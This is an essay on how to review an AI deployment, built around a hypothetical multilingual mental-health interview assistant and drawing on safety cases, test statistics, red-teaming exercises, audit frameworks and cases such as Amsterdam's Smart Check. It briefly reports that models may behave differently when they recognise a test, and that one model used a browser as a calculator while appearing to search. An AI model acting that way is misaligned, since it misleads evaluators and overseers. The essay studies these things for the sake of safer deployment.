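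Most of the reviewer's work is on the argument, because accurate evidence can still fail to support the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The safety case records "defeaters", which are facts that would undo a claim. A defeater for the assistant might be that the test patients spoke about suicide more directly than real patients do.

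RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The health service's claim uses the same number but is far weaker, because it applies to each interview. If the service holds 400,000 interviews a year, it holds 100,000 in three months, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean ten missed alerts. To bring the chance of any missed alert in that period below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate would have to be about one in a billion. The claims aren't directly comparable, since many missed alerts would not end in serious harm, but a reviewer should check whether a probability refers to one interview or to the whole deployment.

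A safety case can also become what critics call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI risk this because they concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case. They also cite an AI safety case that offered evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Another critic, Greenblatt, has suggested that developers concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

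The criticism has some force, since a developer who needs approval has an incentive to write a one-sided case. But test results with no argument are even harder to challenge. Asking the outside reviewers to write the defeaters would help. They could start early, because RobotCorp's decision-maker asks for the case when deciding whether to fund more work, before the controls are in place.

### Thirty thousand interviews without a failure

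Suppose the developer runs 30,000 test interviews and the assistant never misses a stated intention to die. If the true failure rate is *p* and the interviews are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* interviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit for *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three.

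With 30,000 interviews, the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An assistant that failed more often would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. But a rate just below the limit would still mean about 40 missed patients a year across 400,000 interviews. The true number may be zero, and the test can't distinguish zero from 40.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, in discussing drug safety, that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the developer split the tests evenly over the six languages, each language had only 5,000 tests, so the limit for each is 6 in 10,000. If real interviews are also evenly split, all 40 missed patients could be speakers of the same language. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 for every language would take 180,000 tests.

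The figures are worse for suicidal patients. If 5 per cent of both test patients and real patients say they intend to die, the other 95 per cent of test interviews can't produce this failure, no matter how badly the assistant works.

| Test interviews counted | Number without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One language | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
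| Patients who state an intention to die | 1,500 | 20 in 10,000 |
| Such patients in one language | 250 | about 120 in 10,000 |

A suicidal speaker of one of the languages could therefore face a risk of more than 1 in 100 that the assistant misses what she says, even though the developer can truthfully advertise 30,000 interviews without a failure. The developer could learn far more by running all 30,000 interviews with patients who state an intention to die. If the assistant missed none of them, the upper bound on the expected number of missed patients would be about two a year instead of 40. The developer would still need other tests to count false alarms.

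All of these limits depend on assumptions about the test cases:

- **The cases are independent.** If the developer made 30,000 interviews by rewording 300 scripts, they may be worth little more than 300 separate tests, for which the limit is 1 in 100.
- **They resemble real interviews.** The calculation applies to patients like the ones in the test. It gives no protection against a dialect or a way of talking about death that the test left out.
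- **Someone would have noticed a failure.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the markers catch only half of the missed alerts, the limit doubles and allows 80 missed patients a year.
- **The system stays the same.** A new version starts again from zero interviews.

Whether 40 missed patients are too many also depends on how many the nurses miss now. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for comparative evidence, which compares a system with a human or another system. If nurses miss one stated intention in 1,000 interviews, they would miss 400 patients a year, and delaying the assistant could lead to deaths. But few services will have measured this, and a reviewer should ask for the nurses' figure before accepting that the assistant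 improves on it.

### From test patients to real ones

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that tests resemble real use. Bean and colleagues gave their models exam questions on the same medical topics as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the exam while people using it scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced their participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compared the testing needed in healthcare to clinical trials of new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026).

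A technical review should also examine which measures were used. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for psychiatric interviews, compared 12 language models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the experts beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 37 percentage points, but the best models matched or exceeded the experts in expressed empathy. A health service that judged its assistant by whether patients found it kind could easily miss its clinical weaknesses. The environment is a simulation, so the size of the gap may differ in a clinic.

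Reusing real conversations can make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They compared how often the model gave bad replies in this test with how often it did so after release. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted a rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

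The method was much less successful at predicting the rates themselves for one model, GPT-5.4. Overall, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst prediction was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, some of which they have since fixed. They also warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of a million. The researchers work for OpenAI and were assessing its own products, but they finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

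The health service has no past conversations with an assistant to reuse. With patients' consent, it could use recordings of their interviews with nurses, though people may tell a machine either more or less than they tell a nurse. After the review, it would be sensible to start with a small launch in which a nurse reads every transcript the same day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that even a perfectly representative test can miss failures because real queries often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude. It offers a way to forecast risk at that scale from far fewer queries. Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test, so good results are less reassuring if the test was easy to recognise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results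 informative outside the test settings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research organisation, told NPR that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. Both can be right, and a reviewer who gets only test results should report them as results for those tests.

### Failures, misuse and the nurse on call

A failure rate counts all failures equally, so the reviewer should also read the failed interviews. A crash is annoying, but the patient knows about it and can phone. A fluent summary that leaves out a suicide attempt is much worse because nobody has a reason to check it. Some failures are easy to fix once someone sees them. For example, one model in the study by Bean and colleagues gave a participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

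Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine four kinds of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harm that develops through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. All four could occur with the assistant. A patient could learn which phrases move him up the queue. A violent husband could do the interview in his wife's name to find out what she had told the service. A thief could steal the transcripts, and a lonely patient might keep talking to the assistant and skip her appointment.

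Reviewers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm. The rule of three doesn't apply here because attackers are not a random sample of users. Five hundred failed attacks don't show that fewer than 1 in 100 will succeed, since the next attacker may be more skilled, and once one patient posts a phrase that works, thousands can copy it. The reviewer should record who attacked the system, for how long and with what access.

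Reviewers should test safeguards separately, with the rest of the system switched off where possible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to disable the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. If the assistant behaves well only with its filters on, the service depends on them completely, and reviewers should find out how often they fail.

The final safeguard is usually a person, and a project team can easily promise that a nurse will take over without working out how many nurses that requires. If 5 per cent of 400,000 patients state an intention to die, the assistant should raise 20,000 alerts a year. If it also raises a false alarm for one in ten of the others, that adds 38,000, making 58,000 in total, or about 159 a day. At 20 minutes per alert, this would require more than two nurses on duty at all times, before allowing for breaks, busy evenings or the need to speak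 six languages.

A reviewer can test the takeover directly. She could start an interview at three in the morning in the least common language, state an intention to die, and time how long it takes for someone who speaks that language to answer. She could repeat this on several nights when the staff don't expect it. During the trial, the service could also turn the assistant off for an hour and see whether patients reach the phone line. These drills are much cheaper than 30,000 interviews and may find more serious problems.

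### What to watch, and when to review again

At 400,000 interviews a year, the assistant will conduct as many interviews in four weeks of real use as in the entire test. The service can learn from them only if it detects failures, and the worst failures don't appear in the assistant's own records. The service could phone a random sample of patients after their interviews, and check whether people who arrive at emergency departments after a suicide attempt had recently spoken to the assistant. It should also keep tracking the drop-out rate in each language. Before launch, someone needs to decide at what level of each measure the assistant will be suspended and who has the authority to suspend it.

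Williams and colleagues run the same measurements before and after release. A developer that predicted a failure rate in writing can then check it against the results, and reviewers can use the comparison to decide how much weight to give the developer's next prediction.

A review can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues point to changes in instructions, filters, tools, memory and the routing of requests among models, and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automated monitoring of what changes fastest, a new review after events such as a release or serious incident, and periodic in-depth assessments of things that change more slowly, such as management and safety culture.

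If the service and its reviewers agreed on a list of significant changes before launch, there would be less room for argument than under Canada's rule. For the assistant, the list might include a new model, a seventh language, access to another tool, a higher threshold for alerting a nurse, and a cut in night staff. The staffing cut could be the most dangerous of these, even though it changes no software. The service could keep full reviews for changes on the list and rerun the suicide tests overnight after smaller ones, so that rewording a question wouldn't cause a two-month delay.

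### How deep the review should go

Reviews that ask the same questions can deserve very different degrees of trust, depending on how much the reviewers could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe these differences. Their audits would cover a developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it is run. Auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice.

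| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Logs, safety cases, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
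| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. The costs are loose estimates. The most useful part of the scheme may be the column of things an audit can miss. A level 1 auditor relies largely on what the company says, and a health service that sees only "independently audited" in a brochure cannot know that.

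Even a level 4 audit of the developer would not show whether the health service's night nurses can cope. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework closer to this problem. The paper sets five requirements: the framework should examine both the process of building a system and the outcome, cover every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works.

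The framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should answer for each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring, and covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. An interview protocol supplies the questions for each of them. The reviewer also collects data, code and documents, then uses a maturity matrix to rate the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The last part is a report template with four possible grades for the whole system:

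1. The reviewer didn't get enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it lets reviewers publish a refusal of access as a result. Without it, a reviewer who saw very little might feel obliged to write something mildly positive.

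Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. They learned that the firm's leaders had pushed for the project partly to show they were doing something with AI, and one designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still in testing. One intended user wanted to know how the model would affect people downstream and had no way to find out.

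A test of the model would not have found these problems. But the researchers collected no data on either system's performance and interviewed nobody from the affected communities, so the pilots tried out only half of the framework. They had also used the first pilot to design the maturity matrix. They interviewed six experts, recruited through professional contacts, who mostly found the framework sound after a ten-minute presentation. One of the experts, however, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Nobody has yet shown that following the framework's recommendations makes systems safer, which Kim and colleagues say would take a long-term study.

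Their pilots did persuade them that, when money is short, an outside review may be most valuable before anyone has built the system. In the health service, reviewers could ask at that stage whether patients want an automated interview and whether there are enough nurses to answer its alerts. They would still have to return for the tests, but the service might avoid paying for 30,000 interviews without enough nurses to respond to the alerts.

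## What should a cultural and social review examine?

The interview assistant could pass all of these tests and still fail many patients. Suppose it alerts a nurse to every stated intention to die, in all six languages, and the nurse answers within a minute. A woman might still hang up when it asks about suicide, because her mother-in-law is in the room. A man who grew up where doctors locked people up for their politics might refuse to talk to a machine that records him. Neither case would count as a missed alert, because neither patient stated an intention to die.

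A correct translation can still miss what a patient means. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe may describe distress as *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", which the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists among its cultural concepts of distress. An assistant that knew only the dictionary meaning might describe the patient as thoughtful and record no symptoms. If the developer wrote its test interviews in English and then translated them, the tests would probably miss this error, because few of the test patients would use the phrase. People who have worked with distressed speakers of each language should write the test patients' lines in that language.

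A cultural review of the assistant could cover six subjects:

| Subject | Question | What the reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Do the people affected want this, and what would they choose instead? | Some patients would rather wait longer for a person |
| Meaning | How do people express distress when nobody translates for them? | Patients complain of a heavy chest and never mention low mood |
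| Taboo and stigma | What could an honest answer cost someone? | A record of suicidal thoughts could end an engagement |
| Family and religion | Who else takes part in the decision, and who may overhear? | A brother holds the phone, or a patient wants to ask her priest first |
| History | What have this institution and others like it done to these people? | An interpreter once passed patients' details to the immigration police |
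| Data | Who controls what patients say, as individuals and as a community? | The developer wants to keep recordings in the rarest language for other products |

Few of these problems have a purely technical solution. The assistant could begin by asking whether the patient can talk freely, but a woman with her husband beside her can't safely say no. She could type her answers, but he might read them later. Patients, interpreters and staff at women's refuges may know which option is less dangerous, which may vary by household.

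### Who judges what is harmful

Developers often measure safety by paying raters to mark a model's replies as harmful or harmless. If they keep only the majority verdict, they lose any pattern in the disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early attempt to preserve that pattern for chatbot conversations. It collected many ratings of each conversation, recorded the raters' ethnicity, age and gender, and kept the spread of votes within each group.

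In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked at whether culture matters beyond such demographic differences. They grouped raters into cultural zones, using a well-known map of how societies differ in their values. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped explain the safety ratings even after they accounted for standard demographics. They estimate that roughly 10 per cent of the items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters would probably misclassify them as safe if the relevant cultures were poorly represented. The share could be different in ordinary health interviews, since safety datasets often include a lot of provocative material. Most of the datasets they found didn't report where raters came from, so a reviewer who receives a safety score should ask who the raters were.

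Differences between groups can be statistically clear and still small. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images for harm to themselves and to others. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57 for harm to themselves and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Hiring one rater from each group is therefore a poor way to detect a difference of this size, because the Black rater would often give the same score as the White rater or a lower one.

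*PluriHarms* (2026) found that people's judgements of harm depended on both the prompt and the person judging it, and that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions of a consensus. All its raters were in the United States and worked in English, so people can disagree a good deal even within one country.

The wording of reviewers' questions matters too. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that the gap between ratings of harm to oneself and harm to others varied across demographic groups. The researchers couldn't tell whether the groups had different "others" in mind or pictured the same people but made different assumptions about how sensitive they were. Reviewers of the assistant should therefore ask a Portuguese-speaking patient whether a question would upset her, and separately whether it would upset her father.

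### Singapore's exercise in nine countries

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised tests for cultural bias in language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies gathered in Singapore from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Research institutes and public agencies in the nine countries also took part. The model companies agreed to the tests, which covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION.

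To decide what to look for, the organisers first held online workshops where experts gave examples of bias from their own countries and voted on the three kinds that worried them most. Indian participants put caste first, although the American test set that the organisers used as a starting point has no category for it. Vietnamese participants chose age, specifically prejudice against the young.

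The experts then tried to elicit biased replies in English and in a regional language, without knowing which model they were using. They had to write as ordinary users would, with no hacking tricks, and earned more points for succeeding in one message than in three. They flagged replies they thought were biased and explained why, and trained annotators accepted or rejected each flag.

One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif, which Singaporeans would recognise as Chinese, Indian and Malay names. All three men regret their crimes in the dialogue, and a reader who didn't recognise the names would not notice that the model had given each offence to a different ethnic group.

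| Language of the test | Replies flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

Only one message was needed for 86.1 per cent of the accepted examples. In an online follow-up, 308 people from seven countries flagged another 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them.

IMDA takes the results as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English. The results are convincing evidence that ordinary requests can produce biased replies, but weaker evidence of a difference between languages. The percentages are shares of flagged replies, so they don't measure how often the models were biased. IMDA-affiliated staff marked the English replies, while an annotator from each country marked those in its regional language, so differences in how strictly they marked could explain some of the gap. IMDA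 notes that the participants' language skills affected the results and calls the findings indicative.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) offers some further support. In this second exercise, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English. This matters for the health service because its assistant will hold other patients' records.

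In a Thai example from the first exercise, participants gave a model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom that usually describes someone clever or experienced, and the model repeated it. The assistant might similarly accept a brother's claim that his sister's phrase for wanting to die only meant she was tired.

The experts didn't always agree about bias. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to find a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged the reply for leaving out other regions. But many people in India look for a partner from their own region, and IMDA thinks it may be wrong to penalise the model for such a reply. Annotators also struggled to label borderline replies as "harmful" or "not harmful", and some wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better.

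### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Singapore's experts looked for biased replies but didn't ask whether people wanted the chatbots. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients opposed a welfare AI system, but the city went ahead anyway. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports on the case, which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

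The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. Caseworkers were already doing this by hand, and more than half of the investigations they started found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and an investigation may delay payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud in an earlier scandal involving a fraud-detection algorithm.

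By the usual standards, the city did a lot right. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

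The first test, in May 2022, went badly. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures of the original model's fairness to Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
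| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, improving one measure can worsen another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it depends on values as well as statistics.

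The technical team then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved it. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

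City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's feedback led staff to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022, two months before the first test, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The council considered it disproportionate to use an algorithm on everyone when about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that the reweighted model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

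The city answered the objection that the model was disproportionate by saying that caseworkers already checked every application, so the model would only replace one kind of screening with another. It also expected the model to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. If the model had worked, some welfare recipients would have been better off.

It didn't work in the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the score that triggered an investigation, but that the new bias was harder to explain.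 The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city's bias analysis hadn't considered.

Some of the project team wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

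The pilot tested only part of the disagreement between the council and the technical reviewers, so it doesn't show that the council was right and the reviewers were wrong. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, says that the group opposed the system partly because it risked being discriminatory, and the pilot's results support that concern. But the pilot couldn't settle whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. A fair and accurate pilot would not have answered that objection, and the city would probably have continued with the system.

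### What the rules require

In New Zealand, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) makes cultural impact part of a legal test. The Code governs systems that identify or analyse people by their faces, fingerprints, voices and similar traits, and it took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses and on 3 August 2026 for existing ones. An organisation must have reasonable grounds to believe that its use is proportionate to the likely impacts on individuals. To decide this, it must consider the privacy risk, whether the benefit outweighs that risk, and "the cultural impacts and effects of biometric processing on Māori".

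The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Is your biometric system proportionate* describes how these systems might affect Māori. A person's face carries *tapu*, a sacred or restricted quality. *Moko*, traditional facial tattoos, contain information about ancestry, so a photograph of one person can affect a whole family. The guidance suggests storing data about the living separately from data about the dead, and keeping Māori biometric information in New Zealand. It tells organisations to consider whether to consult individuals, extended families or tribes. If an organisation can't address a harmful effect, it must count that effect against the project, though this doesn't automatically rule the project out.

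Tahu Kukutai, a professor of demography at the University of Waikato, criticised the draft code for falling short of Māori expectations. Biometric Update's *Maori expert criticizes New Zealand’s biometric code* reports her argument that biometric information is tied to genealogy and so belongs partly to the group. The final code still seems open to this criticism, since the organisation itself judges whether a use is proportionate to its impacts on individuals.

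The code might not help patients of the invented service even if the service were in New Zealand. It would ordinarily cover an assistant that inferred a patient's mood from her voice, but it exempts health agencies when the biometric information is also health information.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, go further towards group control. If the developer wanted to use recordings in the rarest of the six languages to build a commercial translation tool, the principles would give the community a say in the decision and a share of the benefit, even if every patient had signed a consent form. However, the principles are not law, and they are meant for Indigenous peoples, who have a particular claim to govern themselves. It is less clear who could exercise such control for a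 language group made up of recent immigrants.

The European Union's AI Act requires a broader assessment that is less specific about culture. Under *Article 27*, certain deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups may suffer. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harms occur. The article doesn't require deployers to consult the affected groups, so a health service could list Portuguese speakers as one without talking to any of them.

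This duty should now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendments, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, the category on which Article 27 depends. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of European digital-rights groups, notes that the amendments kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken it, but let deployers refer to their data protection assessments. EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut. In the health service, a data protection assessment would cover who can read the transcripts, but it might not cover whether shame will keep people from calling.

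### Who speaks for a culture?

One person cannot speak for everyone who shares a language. The differences between groups of raters are small, which suggests that one member may reveal little about the rest of the group. IMDA acknowledges that its few experts may not have represented the diversity within each country. A health service that consults one respected elder for each language will probably hear less about what young women need.

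This is a serious problem if the elder votes on behalf of his community, but less serious if he is there for what he knows. An interpreter who explains that a common phrase means wanting to die has found a fault in the assistant, even if she represents nobody. The service can check her explanation with other speakers. To judge need and acceptable risk, it has to hear from many more people, including those who disagree with their community's leaders.

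A majority's norms can also harm a minority. Indonesian participants in Singapore's exercise described a prejudice that associates gay people with AIDS and immorality. They had to know about this prejudice to recognise it in a model's replies, but the model shouldn't adopt it. Likewise, if reviewers learn that some husbands expect to be present at their wives' interviews, the service should find a way for those women to talk alone. It can accommodate other norms, such as a preference for a female voice, without disadvantaging anyone else. Patients' rights are a better basis for deciding which norms to accommodate than the number of people who hold each norm.

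The objection that consultation is often token is harder to answer. In Amsterdam, the council of welfare recipients first saw the plan two years after design began, and members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council of welfare recipients with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". The council's feedback did change the model, but the council had asked the city to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. If he is right, the city needed to decide how it would respond to a refusal before it consulted the council.

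The health service could avoid some of this by consulting people before it buys anything and publishing their answers in their own words. It should also ask what would help patients, not only how to improve the assistant. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Patients might have an equally good idea for the health service, or they might prefer more interpreters.

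## Who should the reviewers be, and who should choose and pay them?

Amsterdam hired Deloitte to check its welfare model, and a Canadian department chooses and pays its own peer reviewers. Auditors in most other fields also work for the organisations they audit, so they have a reason not to upset their clients. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

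Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own private auditor. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

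Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
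- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

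The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported 7 per cent of readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen it. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

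Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few very high readings from the old system reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit but threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

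### How far the result carries over to AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though this comparison over time wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can shop for a lenient one. Repeat checks have the same weakness, because auditors who want to be hired again still gain from a reputation for leniency.

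An AI review is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. A second evaluator could rerun 6,000 of the interview assistant's 30,000 test interviews on the same version and compare the counts of missed alerts. But deciding whether a summary is misleading or a question is humiliating takes judgment, and two careful reviewers may disagree. The bonus would work especially badly for AI reviews, because if reviewers earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer, one who noticed something that everyone else had missed would earn less.

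Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. AI has only a few established evaluators, with different specialities, so a random draw might assign an expert on hacking to judge a mental-health interview. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year, which would save time but give auditor and client longer to grow close.

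The regulator's power to punish also matters. In the year before the Gujarat study, the regulator had ordered water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10 per cent of the plants. American AI companies face nothing comparable. Their executives pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator in a document they signed at the White House in September 2026, but NPR describes the steps as voluntary and reports that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. More honest reports might therefore do less to change an AI company's conduct than they did to change the plants' conduct in Gujarat.

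Even so, it is hard to dismiss the main finding that the same audit firms gave different answers when the client no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their work. Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. But they measured it for only two years, and they warn that auditors and their checkers might eventually collude.

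### Filling the seats on a panel

Independent reviewers can still lack the knowledge to recognise a problem. Suppose the assistant texts each patient to confirm the interview. In one community, which makes up 5 per cent of patients, families often share a phone, and only people from that community would realise that the text could expose someone.

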